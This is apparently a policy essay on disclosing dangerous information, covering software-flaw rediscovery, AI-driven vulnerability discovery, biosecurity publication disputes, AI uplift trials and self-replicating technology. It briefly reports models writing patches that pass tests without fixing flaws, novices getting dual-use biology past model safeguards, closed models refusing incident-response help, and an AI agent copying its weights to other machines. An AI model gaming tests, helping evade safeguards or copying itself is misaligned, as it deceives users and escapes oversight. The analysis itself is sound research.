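| Share that someone else also found | 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year, 40% after 14 years | 12.7% overall: 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android |

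Herr and colleagues' original estimate was higher, at 15 to 20 percent according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. They lowered it after discovering that many reports marked as duplicates in Chrome's database came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting a flaw twice.

The two groups probably got different results because they looked at different flaws. People hunting for rewards tend to search the same popular programs, while an intelligence agency has the skill to use obscure flaws that others ignore. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, which suggests that several people were looking at the same new code or trying the same new idea.

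Both estimates are probably too low, since a criminal or spy who finds a flaw is unlikely to report it. But even if the true rate were twice Herr and colleagues' figure, about three-quarters of flaws would have only one finder. Publishing a flaw will therefore usually tell attackers something they did not know, and it will help defenders more than attackers only if enough people install the patch. The claim that attackers would find it anyway is much weaker for a single flaw than for a technology like encryption, where the mathematics was already public.

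Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if others rarely rediscover flaws and the flaws last for years, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose the ones they hold. But secrets can also leak, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers released exploits from the US National Security Agency, including five for serious flaws. Only one of the five had previously turned up in someone else's attacks, so the danger from the other four came from the leak itself.

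### Exploits and the race to patch

Publishing working exploit code helps attackers more than publishing a description of a flaw does, because they don't have to write the code themselves. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a study that followed attackers and defenders for 15 months. Attackers exploited flaws at a higher rate than defenders patched them in about nine of those months, and defenders were ahead in the other six. The study found that the timing of an exploit's release could give either side the advantage, but that releasing the patch first did not guarantee safety, since some companies can't or won't install it before attackers exploit the flaw.

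*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports more recent data from the security company CrowdStrike, in which 88% of attacks for which exploit code was publicly available began within 48 hours of the code's publication. The figure leaves out published exploits that nobody used, so it doesn't show how often publication leads to an attack. When an attack does follow, though, defenders usually have very little time to prepare.

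Patches work in the long run. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the first two years after its disclosure, and less as more systems get the patch. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes the alliance's finding that attackers first exploited most of 2023's top flaws as zero-days. The year before, the share was under half. Defenders could not have prevented those first attacks by keeping the flaws secret, because the attackers found or bought the flaws themselves.

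Together, these studies support telling the maker about a flaw at once, publishing the flaw with the patch or soon after, and holding back working exploit code for longer. They give little reason to publish an exploit before a patch exists, except perhaps when attackers are already using the flaw.

### The flood of flaws in 2026

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that models found less than 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026.

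Security researchers list known flaws in a shared catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by November 13, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025 by another count. Cornelißen reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In May, Anthropic reported that Microsoft expected the number of its new patches to keep growing for some time.

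The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google likewise found that the number of exploitations had grown by almost 100%. The median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Many flaws published in the autumn may therefore still be exploited.

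#### Anthropic's Glasswing ledger

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026, is a form of gated access in which selected companies and open-source groups can use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. A month into the project, Anthropic had identified more than 10,000 candidate flaws that it considered serious, confirmed 1,726 as real and seen 97 patched, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*.

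Later figures show how the gap developed:

| | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports nearly 12,000 new findings but only 15 new fixes, and calls the result damning. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the number of fixes against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts every patch a project has released, whether or not the project replied to the report. The dashboard showed 208 new patches.

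The number of findings is also a poor basis for comparison, because nobody has checked most of them. By November, outside firms had reviewed about 6,400, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers. The 629 patches equal about one in eight of the reported flaws, which is still a low rate but about twenty times the 0.6% that VulnCheck's comparison implies. None of these figures include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may help explain its tone.

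Some of the backlog is also less dangerous than it looks. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severely. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had yet to review the other nine.

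### When finding outruns fixing

Many open-source maintainers are willing to fix flaws but don't have enough time, whereas the usual argument for a deadline assumes that the maker could patch sooner but has other priorities. Roughly 4,450 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November were still unpatched. Publishing all of them after 90 days would give attackers thousands of new leads without giving maintainers any more time to fix them.

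The alternative is to keep the flaws private for longer, which is safer when rediscovery is rare. At Ablon and Bogart's rate of 5.7% a year, other people would find about 250 of the 4,450 flaws within a year, and at 12.7% they would find about 565. But both rates come from a time when people did most of the searching. If many people now run similar AI models over the same code, others might find half of the flaws, or more than 2,200, within a year.

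Some evidence suggests that rediscovery is rising. Duplicates in the Glasswing ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months, and Garrity had already found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Part of the increase may be due to Anthropic updating the ledger in occasional large batches. Still, AI puts defenders in a difficult position if it both lengthens the queue for repairs and shortens the time they can safely keep a flaw private.

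Defenders can respond by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends setting priorities by actual exploitation, exposure and business impact, not by severity scores alone. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now asks federal agencies four questions about each flaw: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Because attackers exploit so few flaws, defenders can be reasonably safe without fixing them all if they correctly guess which ones matter.

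The curl project responded by becoming more open. Since October 26, 2026, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people can help assess and repair them. More than 90% of the reports it had received in recent years were below high severity. It still handles serious flaws privately. This division seems sensible, because an attacker gains little from a minor flaw and the maintainers get help with most of the reports. It depends on someone judging the severity correctly before the report becomes public.

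AI could also help repair flaws, but so far it seems better at finding them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models of mid-2026 to patch six complicated flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the rest of the program worked. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or wrote a patch that passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, and newer models may do better. Even a perfect patch, however, protects only the users who install it.

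For now, defenders probably still gain more than attackers when researchers report flaws privately to someone who can fix them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher said in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By November, VulnCheck knew of exploits for only two of the 442 CVE entries it credited to Anthropic. The case for publishing unpatched flaws on a fixed schedule is weaker than it was in the early 2000s, at least when maintainers are overwhelmed and not just slow.

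### Hugging Face's defense in July 2026

Defenders also need tools for investigating attacks that have already succeeded. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in at the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that investigators then had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded events. They used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help.

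Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and the model helped it reconstruct the attack's timeline, identify the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, the analysis didn't send the attack data or stolen credentials outside the company.

The incident is good evidence that an open-weight model can be valuable in an emergency, though the estimate of time saved comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. It is much weaker evidence on whether such models help defenders more than attackers overall, since attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

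It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens. Some could instead use the gated programs that OpenAI and Anthropic had for security work, which Mierczuk and colleagues used in their patching tests. But a company would have to enroll before it needed help, and its data would still go to an outside provider. A small company might not have the computers to run a large open model, so a commercial service may be its only practical choice.

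## Does withholding dangerous biology prevent misuse?

Nobody can distribute a vaccine as quickly and cheaply as a software patch, so biologists and officials have argued since 2001 about whether some results should be published at all. Withholding a result prevents misuse only if its holders can keep it private and an attacker would otherwise have used it. Six disputed cases show how hard it is to keep a result private. It is less clear what attackers lack, and the evidence comes mainly from failed weapons programs and recent trials in which novices tried laboratory work with AI help.

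### Mousepox, polio and the 1918 flu

The Australian team whose altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice published its result and method in 2001. The researchers had hesitated to publish, but they wanted to warn people that such a virus was possible. Critics objected, mostly after publication, that someone might use the same approach to make smallpox resist its vaccine. The paper's clearest effect was on policy. In 2004, the National Research Council put making a vaccine ineffective first on its list of experiments that deserve extra scrutiny.

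The American team that assembled poliovirus from mail-order DNA published the results in *Science* in 2002. Members of Congress criticized the journal for printing what they considered a blueprint for terrorists. The team's leader, Eckard Wimmer, replied that other scientists had published all the methods "long before the experiment was conceived", as the bioethicist Engel-Glatter (2014) recounts in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu*. That is a fair defense of the methods section, but the paper also proved that the procedure worked, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard. In 2003 a group of journal editors agreed to screen papers for security risks, though *COVID‐19 and the boundaries of open science and innovation* reports that journals hardly ever reject a paper on those grounds.

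Shortly before *Science* published the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus in October 2005, the US health secretary asked a new advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review it. The board supported publication. Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil protested in the *New York Times* that the virus's genome was essentially a weapon design.

Since the 1918 flu genome was published in 2005, it has become less dangerous in one way and more dangerous in another. In a 2010 experiment, the vaccine against the 2009 swine flu also protected mice against the 1918 virus, so an attack with that virus would probably do less damage than people feared at the time. But more and more people can build a virus from its sequence, as Smith and Sandbrink (2022) point out in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*. An editor deciding whether to publish has to guess at both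 trends, and cannot withdraw the sequence if the guess is wrong.

### The bird flu dispute of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely passes from one person to another, but it has killed about 60% of people with officially confirmed infections. In 2011 two teams altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*.

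The editors referred both papers to the NSABB, whose advice is not legally binding. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never before asked for such a redaction.

Two board members, Michael Osterholm and David Relman, argued that the full papers would make it easier for many scientists to recreate the viruses. They also doubted that the details would help much with preparing for a pandemic, because many countries where H5N1 circulates lacked the means to look for the mutations. Others worried that more laboratories, some without adequate safety measures, would start working with the viruses.

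Supporters of publication replied that scientists need the details to check the work and build on it, and that anyone with the right training could find the methods in textbooks. They also disputed the danger. Mild cases of H5N1 often go uncounted, so some virologists put its true fatality rate between 1% and 33%, compared with about 2.5% for the 1918 virus. Nobody knew whether the altered viruses would spread among people, and no one could ethically test it.

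#### The reversal

In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to a short pause in this kind of experiment. A World Health Organization meeting in February favored full publication after a delay. In late March the NSABB considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

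Some of the earlier alarm had come from misunderstandings of technical details. For example, Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it. Osterholm, who voted against publishing the paper, complained that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted.

Redaction also had practical problems. The plan assumed that vetted scientists would still receive the full details, but nobody had set up a way to choose them or send them the material. Many scientists and editors had already seen the papers by the time the board did, so there was little left to keep secret. And even if *Science*, an American journal, had withheld the methods, the US government could not have made *Nature*, a British one, do the same.

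#### The Dutch export license

The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal counted as exporting dual-use technology, so he needed a license under European export rules. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012, but he and his employer challenged the requirement in court.

Export-control rules exempt basic scientific research. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that Fouchier's work did not qualify, partly because it had a practical aim. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the case did not settle whether a government can require an export license for a journal article. The case applied the older, export-control meaning of dual use to a paper whose danger did not depend on which country received it.

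#### What the pause cost and what defenders gained

The researchers intended a short pause, but it lasted a year, until January 2013. Supporters of the research see the delay as a drawback, since H5N1 was still infecting people and might have acquired the same mutations naturally. But the pause also gave laboratories and governments time to discuss safety measures, and the two papers appeared before it ended.

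Publication gave health authorities a list of mutations to look for. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included findings like these in an inventory of genetic changes for laboratories that monitor H5N1. Fouchier and Kawaoka also argued that their results showed an urgent need to control the disease in poultry and update pandemic plans.

These gains are real but modest. A list of mutations gives an early warning only if someone collects samples from infected birds, sequences them quickly and acts on the result. A mutation that matters in one strain also may not matter in another. The finding that a few changes could make the virus spread between mammals was probably the most useful part for governments, and the redacted papers would have included it.

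### A withheld toxin and a rebuilt poxvirus

Researchers who discovered a botulinum toxin in a baby with botulism in California withheld its sequence until they knew an antitoxin worked. They consulted the journal's editors and several US agencies before announcing the discovery in 2013.

Other researchers complained that they could not check the claim. Government laboratories later tested the toxin and found that it was a hybrid of known types. This redaction worked better than the one proposed for H5N1 because a single team held the information and there was a clear reason to release it once an antitoxin worked. But limiting access probably delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed.

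David Evans's team at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox from mail-order DNA and published the work. The team had support from a company that wanted to develop a new smallpox vaccine. Evans described the result at a World Health Organization meeting in 2016, more than a year before the paper appeared. Critics objected that the same approach could bring back smallpox, which no longer exists in nature, and that safer smallpox vaccines were already available.

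Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* had a committee review it for dual-use risks, decided the benefits outweighed them, and published it in January 2018. As with the unilateralist's curse, it took only one willing journal for the paper to be published. The earlier rejections could not have kept the result secret, because news of it had been public since 2017. The company went on developing its vaccine.

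### The argument from tacit knowledge

Engel-Glatter argues that withholding methods does little to prevent bioterrorism, even when the methods stay secret. An untrained person cannot use the methods section of a virology paper, because it is short and leaves out the skills scientists learn by practice. A trained virologist with enough time and money can work out the missing steps from textbooks. Redaction therefore stops neither of them, but it obstructs honest researchers.

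Several kinds of evidence show that tacit knowledge matters. Members of Wimmer's group told the sociologist Kathleen Vogel that producing live virus from the DNA in the polio experiment had been harder than making the DNA, even though the techniques for this were more than 20 years old. Fouchier said that reproducing his work would take perhaps ten years of training and a high-containment laboratory. The same problem arises in physics, where Western researchers failed for years to repeat a Soviet experiment from the published account and succeeded only after watching it done.

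Weapons programs have had similar trouble. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had money, modern equipment, time and members with graduate degrees, but it failed to make and spread botulinum toxin or anthrax. A substantial part of the Soviet smallpox weapons program could not produce a workable weapon despite having experts and detailed written protocols.

This evidence is strong against the idea that anyone can make a biological weapon at home, but weaker against redaction. Lack of skill only partly explains Aum's failure, since later tests matched the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo to a harmless vaccine strain, which a better-informed group might not have used. The Soviet example shows that written protocols don't easily transfer a skill from one place to another, but the Soviet Union still built a very large biological weapons program.

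Engel-Glatter's division into novices and experts also leaves out the people in between, whom Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help most. This group could include a biologist trained in a neighboring field. One person in this group, who had training and access to the bacteria, probably sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States.

Engel-Glatter accepts that leaving out the methods would significantly delay even experts. She considers withholding them ineffective because it doesn't prevent the attack. But a delay of several years could be valuable if vaccine makers used the time, and some attackers might give up. Her better point is that attackers have easier options. In 1984, followers of an Indian guru in Oregon gave about 750 people food poisoning by putting salmonella in restaurant salad bars, which required no published virology.

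The tacit-knowledge argument also does not cover accidents. The people most able to repeat a dangerous experiment are skilled scientists with good intentions, and they sometimes make mistakes. Smith and Sandbrink cite six SARS infections acquired in three laboratories in 2003 and 2004. Publishing a method may lead more laboratories to use it, which increases this risk even if no terrorist reads the paper. Engel-Glatter would address the risk with stricter laboratory safety rules. These seem a more direct remedy than redaction, but they depend on every country enforcing them.

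### Kits, contract laboratories and basic skills

The barrier may also be getting lower. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Running a whole protocol correctly and recognizing common failures each take weeks to months to learn. Only adapting protocols to new conditions and solving unfamiliar problems can take years.

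Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year, including high-school students, enter a competition to engineer living things.

Commercial services remove some of the remaining work. Kits combine several steps into one, companies make DNA to order, and contract laboratories run tests that a customer cannot. Detailed protocols can help too. Smith and Sandbrink give the example of a published procedure for engineering the COVID-19 virus, written to help researchers from other backgrounds master it.

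These trends are a good reason to expect the barrier to fall, but it is hard to say how far. A biology degree alone does not give someone a virologist's skills. The claim that basic skills are enough for an attack is also hard to check in public, because a convincing demonstration would be dangerous. Outsourcing reduces the skill an attacker needs, but where suppliers screen orders effectively, it adds the obstacle of getting a suspicious order accepted.

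### Can AI replace the missing skill?

By early 2025 the best AI models were scoring higher than biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. These tests don't measure whether a novice can use such advice to do the laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial on this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Anthropic had earlier run a very small laboratory trial, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes in a survey of such studies.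 The most recent trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), compared an early version of the AI model Beam with Kimi K3.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | No evidence that AI helped |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without; no significant difference |
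| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times more accurate with AI than with the internet alone |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | A small number of novices | A written plan for rebuilding a virus | Not statistically significant |

#### The 153-person trial

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people with almost no laboratory experience to use the internet either alone or with the leading AI models of mid-2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and goals to reach, but no instructions. The tasks, modeled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, used a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

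Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. But the AI group did better at growing cells. In that group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

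The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people completed the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial with these success rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold improvement from those models, but not against a twofold one.

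Experts had expected more participants to complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report that these forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the tasks.

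The five people who succeeded without AI, about one novice in 15, learned to do the core tasks in eight weeks from public sources, which counts against the view that such skills always take years. But an attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials, which the researchers supplied, do the full versions of some tasks the researchers simplified, and combine the tasks into one project, which no participant was asked to do.

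#### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The obvious explanation for the small effect is that AI cannot teach manual skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, gives another. The researchers reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for one task, which began with choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer.

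Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, but only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 77 succeeded, or 16%. The success rate among the 29 who started with a correct plan could be as high as 41%. Many of the others failed before manual skill mattered, often after the models gave them wrong advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a new trial to show a larger benefit. A larger benefit seems likely, though the 29 people with a correct plan may also have been more capable than the rest. Participants in the 2025 trial were held back partly by the models' weaknesses, and models improve much faster than people's manual skills.

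#### Better at the computer than at the bench

Zhang and colleagues' result fits this explanation. With AI, their novices beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone, so the novices were not making full use of them. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The study was not fully randomized, and participants knew which group they were in, but those flaws do not easily explain a fourfold difference.

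The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more impressive results in the laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* says non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, and that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. The novices' success alone does not show that AI was responsible, since some of Hong and colleagues' participants succeeded without it.

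People with some training may gain more than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. Half of the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had a background in biology, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory skills, who are closer to the attackers that redacting a paper is meant to stop.

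None of the laboratory trials in the table used 2026 models either. In December 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's new model was highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier ones. That is mildly reassuring about the latest release, but those earlier models were already much better than the models of mid-2025.

AI assistance strengthens the case for withholding a method because it makes published methods more useful to people who could not have followed them alone. But a model that can explain a method may also be able to reconstruct the steps that an editor removed. Redaction would then be less effective than it was in 2012, at least when the missing details follow from textbook knowledge. It would still protect facts that can only come from an experiment, such as which mutations make a particular virus spread.

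### Open science in virology

Most of the debate has been about single papers, but everyday sharing may matter more. "Open science" is a movement to make research easier to find, check and reuse by publishing its data, code and detailed protocols. Smith and Sandbrink think it improves most biological research, including research on pandemics, but they are concerned about a small subset of work on making or altering dangerous viruses.

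In that subset, each practice can help attackers as well as honest scientists. Some experiments test thousands of mutations in a virus to find which ones let it escape the immune system. Vaccine designers need those data, but someone could also use them to make the virus more dangerous. Shared code can reduce the laboratory work an engineering project takes, and a detailed protocol can include some of the tacit knowledge that a normal methods section leaves out. Engel-Glatter's argument relied on methods sections being short, so it applies less well to a protocol written to teach the procedure.

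Smith and Sandbrink propose gated access for the riskiest material. Medical researchers already work this way. British scientists who want to study patients' records apply to a database, whose operators check who they are and what they plan to do. Some systems let researchers run their code on the data without seeing it. A virus database could use the same controls, and journal reviewers could have access to check the work.

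This plan is better than the one for H5N1 because the gate would exist before anyone needed it, but it has drawbacks. Researchers have complained that an existing database of human genetic data is unnecessarily hard to use, and limiting access to famous institutions would exclude scientists in poorer countries. Smith and Sandbrink also warn that researchers with sloppy or invented data might cite security to avoid sharing them. Gating a computer program also fails if others can rebuild it from the published description. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do this.

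#### Preprints

Preprints, papers that scientists post online before journal review, make any system that depends on editors much weaker. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers did some screening before posting. Of the three large servers they looked at in 2022, two had policies on dangerous biology and the third, arXiv, mentioned none. They knew of at least one paper that appeared on arXiv after a biology server had refused it over public health concerns.

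Poste and Gillum (2023), in *Researchers hacked a lab's pathogen containment system*, describe a preprint with detailed instructions for disabling the air-pressure controls that keep germs inside a laboratory. The preprint included a fix, but nothing ensured that laboratories would install it before someone used the attack. Poste and Gillum suggest telling manufacturers and safety officials privately first, as security researchers do. Private disclosure would have suited this case because someone could repair the equipment, but it would not work for a new virus that has no treatment.

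Smith and Sandbrink's most useful suggestion may be to review risky work before it begins. Some scientists already publicly register their plans in advance, and a few journals review a study's methods before the experiment is done. A biosecurity expert could join that review and recommend a safer design or advise against the experiment. In the H5N1 case, the main questions would have come up before there was anything to redact. Smith and Sandbrink acknowledge that this approach suits planned experiments better than exploratory ones. It would not have caught the mousepox result, which surprised the researchers.

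### Why the lack of attacks proves little

No known attack used the research in any of these six cases. This is not much evidence for either side, though supporters of openness may take it as a sign that publication was safe and supporters of restriction may attribute it to luck.

Twenty-five years without an attack is only weak evidence that publishing these papers created a very low risk rather than one ten times higher. If publication had created a 2% chance of an attack each year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 60%. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, it would be about 95%, which is only about 1.6 times as high. The record does count against anyone who expected an attack every few years, because even a yearly risk of 10% would have left only a 7% chance of seeing none.

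The causes of outbreaks are also hard to establish. Investigators first blamed the Oregon salmonella poisonings on careless food handling, and learned that they were deliberate about a year later, after the group's leader accused his own followers. Scientists still disagree about whether the 1977 flu epidemic came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. An attacker who had learned something from a journal article would probably not say so.

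Attacks that secrecy prevented are even harder to observe. Someone who gave up on a weapon because a sequence or method was missing would usually leave no trace. The record would look the same whether or not the botulinum redaction stopped anyone.

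## Does the power to copy itself mark the line?

The disputes over flu viruses and software flaws suggest sharing technologies that stay where people put them and restricting those that copy themselves. Joy's warning about self-replicating machines and organisms also suggests this rule. Applying it would be much easier than estimating the effects of every release. But "self-replicating" can mean several things, and scientists have handled self-replicating technologies in opposite ways, sometimes for good reasons.

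### Three kinds of copying

People use the word for:

- *a harmful agent that reproduces*, such as a pathogen or a computer worm;
- *information that costs nothing to copy*, which includes any computer file;
- *a system that acts to copy itself*, such as an AI agent that breaks into a computer, installs its own weights there and starts them running.

The harm from a pathogen, a worm or a self-copying AI agent can keep growing after the misuser has stopped working. A virus's genetic sequence can't infect anyone until someone builds the virus, no matter how many copies of the sequence exist. Similarly, model weights can't copy themselves until someone runs the model with the tools and instructions to spread.

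### How copying changes the arithmetic

Suppose a criminal breaks into ten computers a day by hand. After 20 days, he has broken into 200. If he instead puts a worm on one computer, and the number of infected computers doubles every day, the total after 20 days is 2^20, or just over a million, with no work from him after the first day.

Doubling requires each copy to reach new hosts before someone removes it. Let R be the average number of successors each copy makes. An outbreak that starts with 100 copies then has 100 × R^n copies in its nth generation.

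| Successors per copy (R) | Copies in the tenth generation | Total copies ever made |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102,400 | Grows until hosts run out |
| 1.1 | 259 | Grows slowly until hosts run out |
| 0.8 | 11 | 500 |

The last total is 100/(1 − 0.8), which includes the original 100.

This threshold can help defenders. If they secure 60% of all computers, a criminal who works by hand can still attack the rest. But the same protection cuts a worm's R from 2 to 0.8, so the outbreak dies out, which also protects most people who didn't secure their computers. A self-replicating technology is therefore most dangerous when defenders can't get R below one in time.

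### Computer viruses and worms

Fred Cohen, a graduate student in California, came up with his first computer virus on November 3, 1983, as an experiment for a weekly security seminar. A high-school student, Rich Skrenta, had already written one that spread on Apple II disks. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) explains that he ran his tests with the consent of the system administrators and avoided exploiting programming mistakes. He wanted to show that the security policies themselves were at fault.

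Cohen worried that people would use viruses, according to a colleague quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A University Professor’s ‘Startling’ Experiments Began It All*. He nevertheless warned about them at two security conferences in 1984. Secrecy would probably have achieved little. *Computer Virus Infections*, a declassified NSA article, cites experiments in which producing a working virus took only 6 to 30 hours.

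Through publication, defenders also learned the limits of detection. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can correctly identify every virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector labels it harmless. The detector would be wrong either way, because the program would spread if labeled harmless and do nothing if labeled a virus. This result is more useful to people designing defenses than to attackers, who can try to evade detectors without it.

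#### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. It disrupted most of the major research centers in the United States, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors. Morris had programmed the worm to copy itself onto one in seven of the computers that already reported having it, so copies piled up and overloaded the machines. He does not seem to have intended this, but he could not recall the worm after releasing it.

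University experts were able to remove the worm from most sites within two days because they had copies to take apart and colleagues to share fixes with. Keeping the worm's workings secret from them would have prolonged the outbreak. But GAO found that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage, which is a good reason not to give everyone the working code.

The auditors also found that nobody was responsible for security across the whole Internet. By then, the Defense Department had funded a response center at Carnegie Mellon University, which became CERT/CC, the go-between for reports of software flaws. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* reported that security had improved at many sites by July 1989, but that the network was still vulnerable.

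#### WannaCry

The WannaCry worm of May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers, according to Fortune (2017), and demanded payment to unlock them. It spread with an exploit that the NSA had kept secret and then lost to thieves. According to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, the company had issued a patch on March 14, about two months before the attack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws and compared the theft of the exploit to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

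Smith's complaint is fair, though it draws attention away from the flaw in Microsoft's own product. Microsoft could not fix the flaw while the NSA kept it secret. But the worm appeared only after the exploit leaked, which supports guarding working exploits. It then spread because many owners had not installed the available patch. The same flaw helped another worm, NotPetya, cause more than $10 billion in damage later that year.

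If a leaked exploit works on only one machine at a time, attackers still have to use it repeatedly, but if it can drive a worm, a single leak and a single attacker may be enough to infect many machines.

### Gene drives

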